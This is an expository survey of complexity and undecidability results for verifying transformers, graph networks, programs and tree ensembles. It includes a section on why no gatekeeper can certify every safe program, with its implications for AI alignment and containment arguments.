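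Transformer encoders read a text and output a classification without generating any text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether there is a text on which a given encoder outputs 1, meaning that it accepts the text. They prove that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders with hard attention. Many verification queries take the form of this question. For example, to verify that a model accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, one searches for an accepted text in which a key has no value after it.

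The proof uses a tiling problem. Each row has one tile more than the row before it, neighbouring tiles have to match, and the first and last tiles are given. The rows can represent successive snapshots of a Turing machine's tape, so no algorithm can always decide whether a complete tiling exists. A tiling can be written row by row as a text with one token per tile. The encoder's first two layers compute the row and column of each tile. The third layer uses hard attention to compare each tile with the next one and with the tile in the same column of the next row. For example, if rows and columns start at 0, the tile in row 2, column 1 is the fifth token, and the tile in row 3, column 1 is the eighth. The fourth layer combines the results, and the encoder accepts exactly the valid tilings.

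This construction requires a positional embedding that supplies each position's number $i$ and the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + i$. Both values grow without limit, but for any given text, a precision of a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough.

If the query limits the length of the text, the problem is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete when it is written in binary, as with a limit on steps. The problem is also decidable if the encoder's arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits. The encoder can then distinguish only finitely many positions and scores, so a very long accepted text can be shortened and still be accepted. If the positional embedding repeats with a fixed period, the shortest accepted text, if there is one, has at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXP. For arbitrary embeddings, the problem is NEXP-hard.

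### Softmax attention and word counts

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether their hardness results extend to softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that undecidability does extend, even with two softmax attention layers and no positional embedding.

Their transformer multiplies word counts by averaging. For example, a text with three a's, two b's and an end marker has six tokens. Averaging over all positions gives the share of a's, 3/6. A ReLU unit then keeps this value at the positions with a b and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Averaging again gives $(2 \cdot \tfrac36)/6 = 1/6$, which is the product of the two counts, $3 \cdot 2$, divided by $6^2$. Repeating these steps produces any polynomial in the word counts, divided by a power of the text's length. The transformer can therefore accept exactly the texts whose word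 counts solve a given polynomial equation. Whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

Undecidability therefore depends on neither hard attention nor positional embeddings. Both proofs do need the precision to grow with the length of the text.

### Fixed precision and very long counterexamples

Fixed precision makes these problems decidable, but they can still be extremely hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one earlier position, such as the most recent of those with the highest score. Even with a constant number of bits per number, deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and it contains NEXP.

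Here too, the accepted texts describe tilings, but every tile is labelled with the binary number of its column. With four bits, each row runs from 0000 to 1111. The transformer checks that the numbers increase by one along each row, and finds the tile in the same column of the previous row by attending to the most recent position with the same number. With $n$ bits, a row has $2^n$ columns, which is enough space for a machine that counts through all binary numbers with $2^n$ digits. The shortest accepted text then has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, while the size of the transformer is only polynomial in $n$. For $n = 8$, that is more than $10^{77}$ symbols, and the transformer would reject every shorter text it was tested on.

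Attending to the *most recent* match is important here. If every layer instead attends to the earliest match, the problem is in NEXP.

| Attention | Information about position | Precision | Does any text make it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $i$ and $1 + \dots + i$ | grows with length | undecidable |
| Softmax | none | grows with length | undecidable |
| Softmax or hard | repeats periodically | fixed | in NEXP |
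| Hard | any embedding | fixed | decidable, NEXP-hard |
| Hard, one position | mask | fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) studies how long the training texts must be for a learner to get a transformer's behaviour right at every length. It proves that no computable bound on this training length exists in general. For a restricted class equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, an exponential length is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

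### Deployed language models

Deployed language models meet only some of these assumptions. Most hide later tokens with a mask, but they use softmax attention, fixed-precision numbers and a maximum text length. The undecidability results don't apply when precision and length are fixed, because a verifier could in principle try every text. This is infeasible in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens.

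The EXPSPACE result doesn't carry over directly either. Transformers that attend to one position at a time can express everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, and may need far fewer parameters to do so. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how the parameter counts compare. They also describe transformers as still largely out of reach of existing formal verification tools, unlike feedforward networks.

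Language models are iterated models because each token they generate becomes part of their next input, and the number of steps is the number of generated tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they can write out intermediate steps and the embedding encodes distances between tokens. The proof doesn't round attention scores to a fixed precision, and it scales them with the logarithm of the text's length. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what such models compute. A cap on the number of generated tokens removes the undecidability, as a step limit does for recurrent networks.

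Replacing attention may not make verification easier. State space models instead update a fixed-size memory as they read a text, and *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) finds complexity results for them similar to those for transformer encoders.

### Graph networks

Graph networks, also called message-passing networks, take a graph as input, such as a molecule or a social network. In each layer, every node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, for example by adding them. A node's output after $L$ layers depends on all nodes up to $L$ edges away. If every node has at most 10 neighbours, five layers can involve 73,811 nodes, and the count grows exponentially with the number of layers. A small graph network can therefore have a very large counterexample, even though it runs for a fixed number of steps.

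The search for such a graph remains hard even when the number of neighbours is limited. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (2026) shows this for networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' vectors. Low precision appears to help somewhat, since *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) places the problem in PSPACE, which lies within NEXP. Many graph networks also have a readout, a step that combines the vectors of all nodes in the graph. Verifying low-precision networks with a readout is still decidable but "highly intractable", according to *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025).

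## Programs: what cannot be decided and what can be proved

Verification is undecidable for iterated networks and idealised transformers because these models can simulate arbitrary programs. The proof for programs themselves takes a few lines and shows what undecidability rules out. This matters because several authors have drawn far-reaching conclusions about AI from undecidability.

### From halting to a forbidden act

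Suppose an algorithm $H$ could decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts on that input. Then a program $G$ could take the text of any program $p$ and use $H$ to decide whether $p$ halts when given its own text. $G$ loops forever if $H$ outputs "halts", and halts otherwise. Given its own text, $G$ therefore halts exactly when $H$ outputs that it does not. $H$ is wrong about $G$, so no such algorithm exists.

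Safety inherits this difficulty. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. A program must never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. For any program $M$ and input $w$, consider this program:

1. Run $M$ on $w$, blocking all its outside effects.
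2. If that run ends, open the safe.

The program is safe exactly when $M$ never halts on $w$. A gatekeeper that always correctly decided whether a program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues used this construction in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI.

The difficulty remains even though the gatekeeper may read all the code and has no time limit, and even when the code is easy to follow. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Each step is easy to understand, but the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem.

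### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs.

To prove it, let $A$ be a program that has the property and $B$ a program that lacks it. For a given $M$ and $w$, construct two programs that first run $M$ on $w$. If $M$ halts, one then behaves like $A$ and the other like $B$, so a correct verifier must give them different verdicts. If $M$ never halts, both programs run forever without producing any output, so they behave identically and get the same verdict. Comparing the two verdicts would therefore decide whether $M$ halts on $w$.

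*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) uses such a pair in a proof checked by the proof assistant Rocq. The two programs search for a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation instead of running $M$. For $x^2 - y^2 - z^2 = 1$ the search ends at (1, 0, 0), and for $x^2 + 1 = 0$ it never ends. Deciding whether such equations have solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which also underlies the undecidability of softmax transformers.

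Rice's theorem is about methods that work for *all* programs, with no limit on time or memory. It covers only questions about behaviour, so questions about a program's text can be easy. For example, a gatekeeper can check whether a program contains an instruction for opening the safe, and a program without one cannot open it. Admitting only programs without the instruction is sound but incomplete, because it also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

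### What a gatekeeper can confirm

No gatekeeper can decide safety, but one can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. Pérez-Acle asks which other verdicts can be confirmed by a procedure that eventually confirms every true case and never a false one, though it may run forever on false ones.

No procedure can do this for "$M$ never halts". Otherwise, one could run it alongside $M$ itself, and one of the two would eventually give the answer to the halting problem. A verdict is therefore impossible to confirm in general if it can be made to depend on $M$ never halting. Pérez-Acle constructs such cases for three rules:

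| Rule | Obeys the rule exactly when $M$ never halts | Breaks the rule exactly when $M$ never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Run $M$, then open the safe | No such program |
| Publish the same report whatever the value of a secret bit | Run $M$, then publish the bit | If the bit is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run $M$, then publish 0 |
| Eventually answer every request $n$ | Run $M$ for $n$ steps. Loop forever if it has halted, otherwise answer | Run $M$, then answer |

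A gatekeeper can therefore confirm violations of a prohibition, but not compliance with it. It can confirm neither violations nor compliance for confidentiality and eventual response. The confidentiality rule ignores timing, so a report that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow.

Pérez-Acle proves that a verdict about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a finite record can settle it and an algorithm can list the possible records. Such a record can show that a program opened a safe, whatever happens later, but it cannot show that the program never opens it. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act where possible, such as publishing a signed statement before taking any other action.

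Every sound gatekeeper also fails to approve some safe program of about its own length. This program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper would accept as proof of the program's safety, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound gatekeeper can never accept such evidence, because the program would then open the safe, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple gatekeepers, and each was fewer than 950 characters longer than the gatekeeper's code.

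### What a time limit costs

If the rule covers only the first $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle shows that no always-correct method can be much faster. For any much faster gatekeeper, there is a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives before the $T$ steps are up is therefore wrong. In the worst case, an always-correct gatekeeper needs $T$ steps, up to a constant factor, although the program's length grows only with the number of digits in $T$.

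The same argument applies to real computers. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so after $2^m$ steps it must have repeated one. Running it that long settles whether it is safe, but for $m = 100$ this takes about $10^{30}$ steps. No method that is always correct is much faster in the worst case, so a much faster check has to leave some programs undecided.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle also measured how often they arise by chance. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

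Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises for adversarial programs, not typical ones. The simulation supports this for programs made of random instructions, but people and AI systems don't write programs at random. A program that counts down from a number $d$ before opening the safe needs only a few instructions, and a large enough $d$ defeats any fixed test.

Longer tests did not eliminate false alarms about confidentiality. At every test length of 64 steps or more, 0.03% to 0.37% of compliant programs failed, depending on program length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

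### Programs with fewer features

Godefroid and Yannakakis (2016), in *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, study programs whose variables can only be true or false. They ask whether such a program can reach a given line, for example the one that opens the safe. This is always decidable, but the difficulty depends on which features the program uses:

| Boolean program | Can it reach the line? | If procedures exchange only a few bits |
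|---|---|---|
| No loops, no procedure calls | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Loops, no procedure calls | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No loops, non-recursive calls | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Recursive calls | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Deciding whether a program without loops or calls can reach a given line is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because each run is short, so the inputs and choices that lead to the line serve as a certificate. It is NP-hard because the program can read an assignment of true and false, evaluate a logical formula, and reach the line if the formula is true. Finding a counterexample in a feedforward ReLU network, which also computes without loops, is NP-complete too.

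Procedure calls allow a short program to run for a very long time even without loops. If each of 50 procedures calls the next one twice, the program makes about $10^{15}$ calls. Godefroid and Yannakakis use such calls to evaluate formulas that alternate between "exists" and "for every". Each procedure tries both values of one variable and combines the two results, using "or" if the variable is quantified by "exists" and "and" if it is quantified by "for every".

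If a program's procedures exchange only a fixed number of bits, a verifier can analyse each one separately and reuse the results. For deterministic programs without loops, it can do this in polynomial time by running each procedure once on every possible input and recording the outputs in a table. Narrow interfaces can therefore make exact verification fast, but the condition is strict because it also limits how many bits of input the program can read.

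Boolean programs are useful even though few real programs are Boolean. Microsoft's SLAM project verifies Windows device drivers by replacing a C program's data with true-or-false facts, such as whether the driver holds a lock. The resulting Boolean program can do everything the driver can and possibly more, so if it can't reach an error, neither can the driver. If it reaches an error that the driver can't, SLAM adds more facts and checks again.

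Verification can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, if they have infinitely many possible inputs. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, studies programs in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, so they always halt. For any Turing machine $M$ and input $w$, one such program takes a number $t$, runs $M$ on $w$ for $t$ steps, and outputs 1 if $M$ has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program outputs 0 for every $t$ exactly when $M$ never halts on $w$. Since no algorithm can decide for every $M$ and $w$ whether $M$ halts on $w$, no algorithm can decide for all such programs whether the output is always 0.

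Some questions are easier to answer for programs that always halt. Suppose a program must give the same output for every input. If it always halts, a verifier can confirm a violation by finding two inputs with different outputs, but cannot confirm compliance in general. Matos shows that a verifier can confirm neither for arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem also fails for programs that always halt, because a verifier can decide whether the output for the input 5 is 0 by running the program. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) characterises exactly which properties are decidable for these programs.

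### Two conclusions about AI

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Rice's theorem that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of trying to establish it afterwards. The paper assumes a judge function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If a model always halts and its input has $L$ bits, a verifier can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge function to each output.

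Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually infeasible. They suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing every output the judge rejects with a default it accepts. They also point out that an agent can run forever by calling a model in a loop, even if the model always halts. To prevent this, they would add a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), presents their argument as support for building AI from components with proven safety properties.

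Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. Decidability also requires a finite set of inputs, as the step-counting program shows. In their proposal, the filter provides the actual guarantee, and it is only as good as the judge. For many of the things we want from an AI system, nobody knows how to write that judge.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects halting as a solution and concludes, much more pessimistically, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He concedes that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system. But a system that modifies itself may take on many configurations, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a logical statement holds in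 every finite structure. He also applies Rice's theorem to the modification step. For modification rules that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, he proves under some technical conditions that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the step preserves its safety status.

That conclusion does not follow from the theorem. Suppose "safe" means that a program returns an even number for every input. Each modification changes an output of 0 to 1 and adds 2 to every other output. The next version of a safe program is safe exactly when the current version never outputs 0, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. But if the first version always returns 2, the later ones return 4, 6, 8 and so on. This system meets the theorem's conditions and never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that every version is safe.

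Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem make any sufficiently expressive AI unpredictable. This conclusion is too strong, because developers can choose to write predictable programs in a language that also allows unpredictable ones.

### Proofs supplied with programs

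Undecidability means that no method works for all programs, but a particular program may still have a short proof of safety, even if it runs forever. Suppose a program starts with $x = 2$, repeatedly adds 2, and opens the safe if $x$ is ever odd. The number is even at the start and every step keeps it even, so the safe stays closed. The proofs for neural controllers use the same argument, but replace the even numbers with a region that the system cannot leave.

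Finding such a proof can be arbitrarily difficult, but checking one that is written out in full is easy, because a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in 1997, uses this difference by having the supplier of a program also supply a proof that it is safe. The recipient runs the program only if the proof passes the check. The program's author usually has some idea of why it should work, which is a much better starting point for finding a proof than the code alone.

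A gatekeeper of this kind rejects safe programs that come without a proof. Little is lost by rejecting "run $M$, then open the safe". Pérez-Acle points out that rejecting safe programs is acceptable as long as the gatekeeper admits every program it must admit. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, makes the same compromise by rejecting any program it cannot prove safe.

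Some programs of practical importance have machine-checked proofs of correctness. For the operating-system kernel seL4, the proof shows that the C code meets its specification, assuming among other things that the hardware works correctly. For the C compiler CompCert, it shows that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm could decide these properties for every kernel or every compiler. In both projects, the developers designed the software with the proof in mind. The original proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years and was some 200,000 lines long, for fewer than 10,000 lines of C.

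A proof checker can be a small, fixed program that doesn't need to match the abilities of the system that wrote the proof. This answers another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments, that only a second general AI could adequately supervise the first, that the second would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. He also objects that proof-carrying code would stop an AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but it makes the system less capable rather than less safe.

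*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that any accurate and trusted verifier must abstain on some program that people can conclude halts. A verifier is accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. The simplest example is a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, loops forever if the verdict is "always halts", and otherwise stops. An accurate verifier can't give that verdict, because the program would then loop forever, so the program stops. People who trust the verifier can follow this argument and conclude that the program halts.

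Panigrahy and Sharan infer that no accurate and trusted system reasons at human level. But they count a system as falling short of human level if it fails on a single problem that a person can provably solve, and the problem they use is built around the verifier itself. The result therefore has little bearing on whether a verifier can handle the programs that people need.

AI may be able to reduce the work of writing proofs. Brossard's 1,919-line Rocq development is a small example, since he credits Anthropic's model Claude with helping to draft it. An AI that writes proofs doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them. However, Brossard's proof is of a theorem. To verify software, someone also has to write a specification of what the program should do, and a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in that specification.

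## Properties other than robustness

Robustness is easy to check for a single decision tree and hard to check for a ReLU network, but other questions about behaviour put the model classes in a different order of difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three classes of models with binary features: decision diagrams, perceptrons, and ReLU networks with hidden layers. Decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may join again, and no path through them tests the same feature twice. Perceptrons compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

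### Explaining one decision

A rejected applicant might ask how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. This is a robustness question in which distance is the number of changed features. The applicant might also ask which features' current values guarantee the rejection, whatever values the other features take.

The four-leaf tree from the section on decision trees rejects the point (3, 5) and has two accepting leaves. Inputs reach leaf B if $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 > 9$, and leaf C if $x_1 > 5$ and $x_2 \le 2$. Changing $x_2$ alone can move the point to B, so one change is enough to make the tree accept. Moving it to C requires changing both features. The value $x_2 = 5$ guarantees rejection for any $x_1$, because it rules out both accepting leaves.

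A set of an input's features guarantees a decision tree's output exactly when it includes, for every leaf with the other output, at least one feature on which the input disagrees with that leaf. Checking a given set takes one pass over the leaves, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is NP-complete. How useful a feature is depends on which leaves the other chosen features already rule out, and every known method tries a great many combinations in the worst case.

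Sorting finds the smallest set of features that guarantees a perceptron's decision. Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the perceptron accepts if the sum is at least 5. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) has a sum of 8, so it is accepted. In the worst case, every feature that isn't fixed is 0. Fixing the first feature then guarantees a sum of 4, and fixing the second as well guarantees 7, so these two are enough. Each feature adds the same amount to the guaranteed sum regardless of which others are fixed, so taking the largest amounts first always gives the smallest set.

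Counting the inputs that a model accepts is easy for decision trees and hard for perceptrons. Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so the count is the sum of the numbers of inputs that reach each accepting leaf. The perceptron above accepts 9 of the 16 possible inputs, but sorting its weights does not give this number. Counting a perceptron's accepted inputs amounts to counting the solutions of a Knapsack problem, which is #P-complete.

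| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of features settle the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that settles the output | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Number of inputs with a given output | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

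Counting is easier for perceptrons than for networks, although both problems are #P-complete. If a perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can keep a table of how many inputs give each possible sum and read off the exact count. For large weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. For ReLU networks, exact counting stays #P-complete even with small weights, and no such approximation algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

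Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if answering the question has lower computational complexity for the first class. They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the choice of questions. The ranking also reflects how hard the question is for an algorithm, not for a person. For example, people can often easily see what determines the decision of a tree with ten leaves, although the general problem is NP-complete.

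### Features that never matter

Decision trees are again easier to analyse than perceptrons when the question is about the whole model instead of one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that finding the smallest set of features that determines the output on every input takes polynomial time for decision trees and is coNP-complete for perceptrons.

A single decision may have exponentially many sufficient sets of features from which none can be dropped, but the whole model has only one, which contains every feature that can change the output on at least one input. An algorithm can therefore find this set by testing the features one at a time. In a decision tree, a feature belongs to the set exactly when two leaves with different outputs conflict on that feature and no other, so comparing all pairs of leaves is enough.

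For a perceptron, the same test can be hard. Suppose the weights are 4, 6, 8 and 1, and the perceptron accepts if the sum is at least 8. The last feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 7, which is impossible because they are all even. In general, the test is to decide whether some of the other weights have a sum within a narrow range, which is a form of the NP-complete Subset-Sum problem.

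If the last feature is a protected attribute such as gender, this is a question about fairness. A lender can see that gender has a non-zero weight in a scoring formula and still not know whether it ever changes a decision. In practice, this is often fairly easy to check. If the weights are small, the lender can again tabulate the possible sums. If all the other features vary continuously, their weighted sum covers an interval, and the lender only has to compare the ends of that interval with the threshold.

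### Ensembles of trees and of linear models

Adding trees makes all four questions in the table harder. In their 2025 paper on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues show that finding the smallest settling set becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-complete and that counting becomes #P-complete. They also study Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of learning its value, over all orders of learning the features. If the features are independent, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for one decision tree but is #P-hard for an ensemble.

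Most of these questions, like robustness, can be answered in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding the smallest settling set, which is NP-hard even for one tree. Fixing the number of trees still lowers the complexity of this problem from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to NP.

These problems stay hard even when the number of linear models is fixed. With two perceptrons, finding the smallest change is NP-complete and checking a settling set is coNP-complete. One perceptron can test whether a weighted sum is at least 1,000, and the other whether it is at most 1,000. If the ensemble accepts only when both do, it accepts exactly the selections that add up to 1,000, so finding an accepted selection is again Subset-Sum. With five perceptrons, finding the smallest settling set is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This last problem is easier for a single perceptron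 than for a single tree, but harder for five perceptrons than for five trees, if NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ differ.

Combining ReLU networks, however, doesn't move any of these questions into a higher complexity class, because an ensemble of networks is itself a larger network.

### "For every" and "there exists"

The complexity of a question about a ReLU network depends largely on how the question alternates between "there exists" and "for every". By Sontag's theorem, introduced earlier, a question about a fixed network lies no higher in the polynomial hierarchy than these alternations indicate. Wurm organises his paper around this principle. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so showing that a problem is complete for its level requires a separate hardness proof.

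The network column of the table fits this pattern. Finding the smallest change means deciding whether there exists an input with a different output, which is in NP. Finding the smallest settling set means deciding whether there exists a set of features such that, for every value of the others, the output stays the same, which is in $\Sigma_2^P$. For decision trees, checking the "for every" part takes only polynomial time, so the settling set problem is in NP.

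Comparing two inputs or two networks doesn't raise the level as long as "for every" applies to all the unknowns. Three such properties are common in practice:

- A network is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the output. Wurm notes that regulators impose this on credit scores, for example.
- A classifier is counterfactually fair, in Wurm's version, if changing a protected attribute and nothing else never changes the class. A classifier that infers gender from other features can therefore pass.
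- Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every input, as a compressed copy of a network should.

Wurm shows that all three, like robustness, are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The proofs reuse his network that counts the satisfied clauses of a formula with $m$ clauses. Subtracting $m-1$ from the count and applying ReLU gives a network $g$ whose output is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable. Checking whether $g$ is equivalent to the constant zero therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

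For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and uses the network

$$\text{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If $g$ is zero everywhere, this output is always zero, so it never falls. If $g(z) = 1$ for some $z$, raising $t$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The network is therefore monotone in $t$ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The construction for fairness is similar, with $t$ as the protected attribute.

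Existing verifiers can check these properties if the user joins two copies of the network and gives both the same values for the inputs that must not change. However, the exact properties may be too strict. One such property requires that a network's output not depend on secret features at all. Wurm observes that a network will fail this requirement if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, typically by a margin too small to matter.

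A more useful requirement is that for every person in one group, someone in the other group gets nearly the same output. This has one more quantifier alternation, so the principle places it only at the second level of the hierarchy, like the search for backdoor triggers. It is an open question whether it is complete for that level.

### When the weights may vary

All of this assumes that the weights are known exactly. Radiation or an attack can flip bits in the memory that stores them, and analogue chips reproduce them only approximately. A verifier then has to decide whether some choice of weights within the stated tolerances produces a forbidden output on some input.

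Wurm proves that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks of identity units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. Such networks are easy to check when the weights are fixed. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and many theorists expect it to be larger.

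The extra difficulty comes from products of unknown weights. Suppose the input is 1, and the weights $u$ and $v$ may each lie between ½ and 2. One path through the network outputs $u$, another outputs $v$, and a third passes through both weights and outputs $uv$. Suppose also that an output is forbidden if $uv = 1$ and $u = 2v$. Both equations hold only for $u = \sqrt2$ and $v = 1/\sqrt2$, so the faulty weights are irrational. Larger networks can combine so many equations of this kind that no short certificate for the fault is known.

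The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows. Many exact verifiers use integer programming, which treats the weights as constants. Wurm points out that no polynomial-size integer program can express the version with uncertain weights unless ∃ℝ equals NP. His proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. The complexity is open if each weight is used only once, or if only a single weight is faulty.

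### Sensitivity of tree ensembles

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, ask whether changing a given set of features can ever change an ensemble's decision while the other features stay the same. The verifier must also find the starting input, which is given in a robustness query.

For ensembles, deciding whether changing given features can change the decision is NP-complete, even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. The proof takes a 3-SAT formula and adds a new variable $v$ and a clause that requires $v$ to be true. Each clause becomes a small tree, as in the proof by Kantchelian and colleagues, and the sum of the trees' outputs is positive only if all the clauses are true. At a satisfying assignment, switching $v$ to false changes the decision. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the sum is negative everywhere, so changing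 $v$ never changes the decision.

Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard for trees of depth 2. The result on perceptrons implies that it is, because a perceptron with 0/1 features is a sum of stumps (trees of depth 1). Sensitivity to one feature is therefore NP-complete even for sums of stumps, although their robustness over a box is easy to check.

That argument needs leaf values with many digits, but small numbers are enough if the trees have depth 2. Suppose an ensemble consists of the trees that count how many of $m$ two-variable clauses an assignment satisfies, plus a stump that contributes $-(k - \tfrac12)$ if $v$ is true and $-(m+1)$ if $v$ is false. The sum is positive only if $v$ is true and at least $k$ clauses hold. The decision therefore depends on $v$ exactly when some assignment satisfies at least $k$ clauses, and deciding whether such an assignment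 exists is NP-complete.

Ahmad and colleagues also remark that the problem stays NP-hard when the number of trees is fixed, but this would imply P = NP. A verifier can try every choice of one leaf per tree for each of the two inputs. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each, there are at most $n^{2K}$ choices, and each is easy to check.

A single pair of inputs shows that an ensemble is sensitive, but not how often it is sensitive. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts sensitive regions. The trees' thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and a box is sensitive if a limited change to the chosen features leads to another box whose output differs by more than a set amount. In the paper's example with two trees and two features, 2 of the 9 boxes are sensitive.

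Their tool, XCount, estimates this number to within a chosen percentage, with a chosen probability of being right. With a margin of 10% and a probability of at least 90%, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within half an hour each, while the best exact counter solved 721. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require sensitivity on at most 1% of the input space. But the number of boxes is a poor measure of how many people are affected, because some boxes are much larger than others and many contain nobody.

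### Proving monotonicity tree by tree

Some properties hold for an ensemble if they hold for each of its trees. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, uses this to verify a model that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide towards a riverbank or another open face. The model sums the outputs of 100 trees, uses four features and was trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. One requirement is that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.

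The direct method gives a solver two copies of the ensemble, with inputs that differ only in the strength of the shaking, and has it search for a case in which stronger shaking lowers the predicted risk. Proving that no such case exists took 480 seconds. Kumar then checked each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as the shaking gets stronger, their sum can't fall either, so 100 successful checks prove the property for the whole ensemble. Together, the checks took 0.6 seconds.

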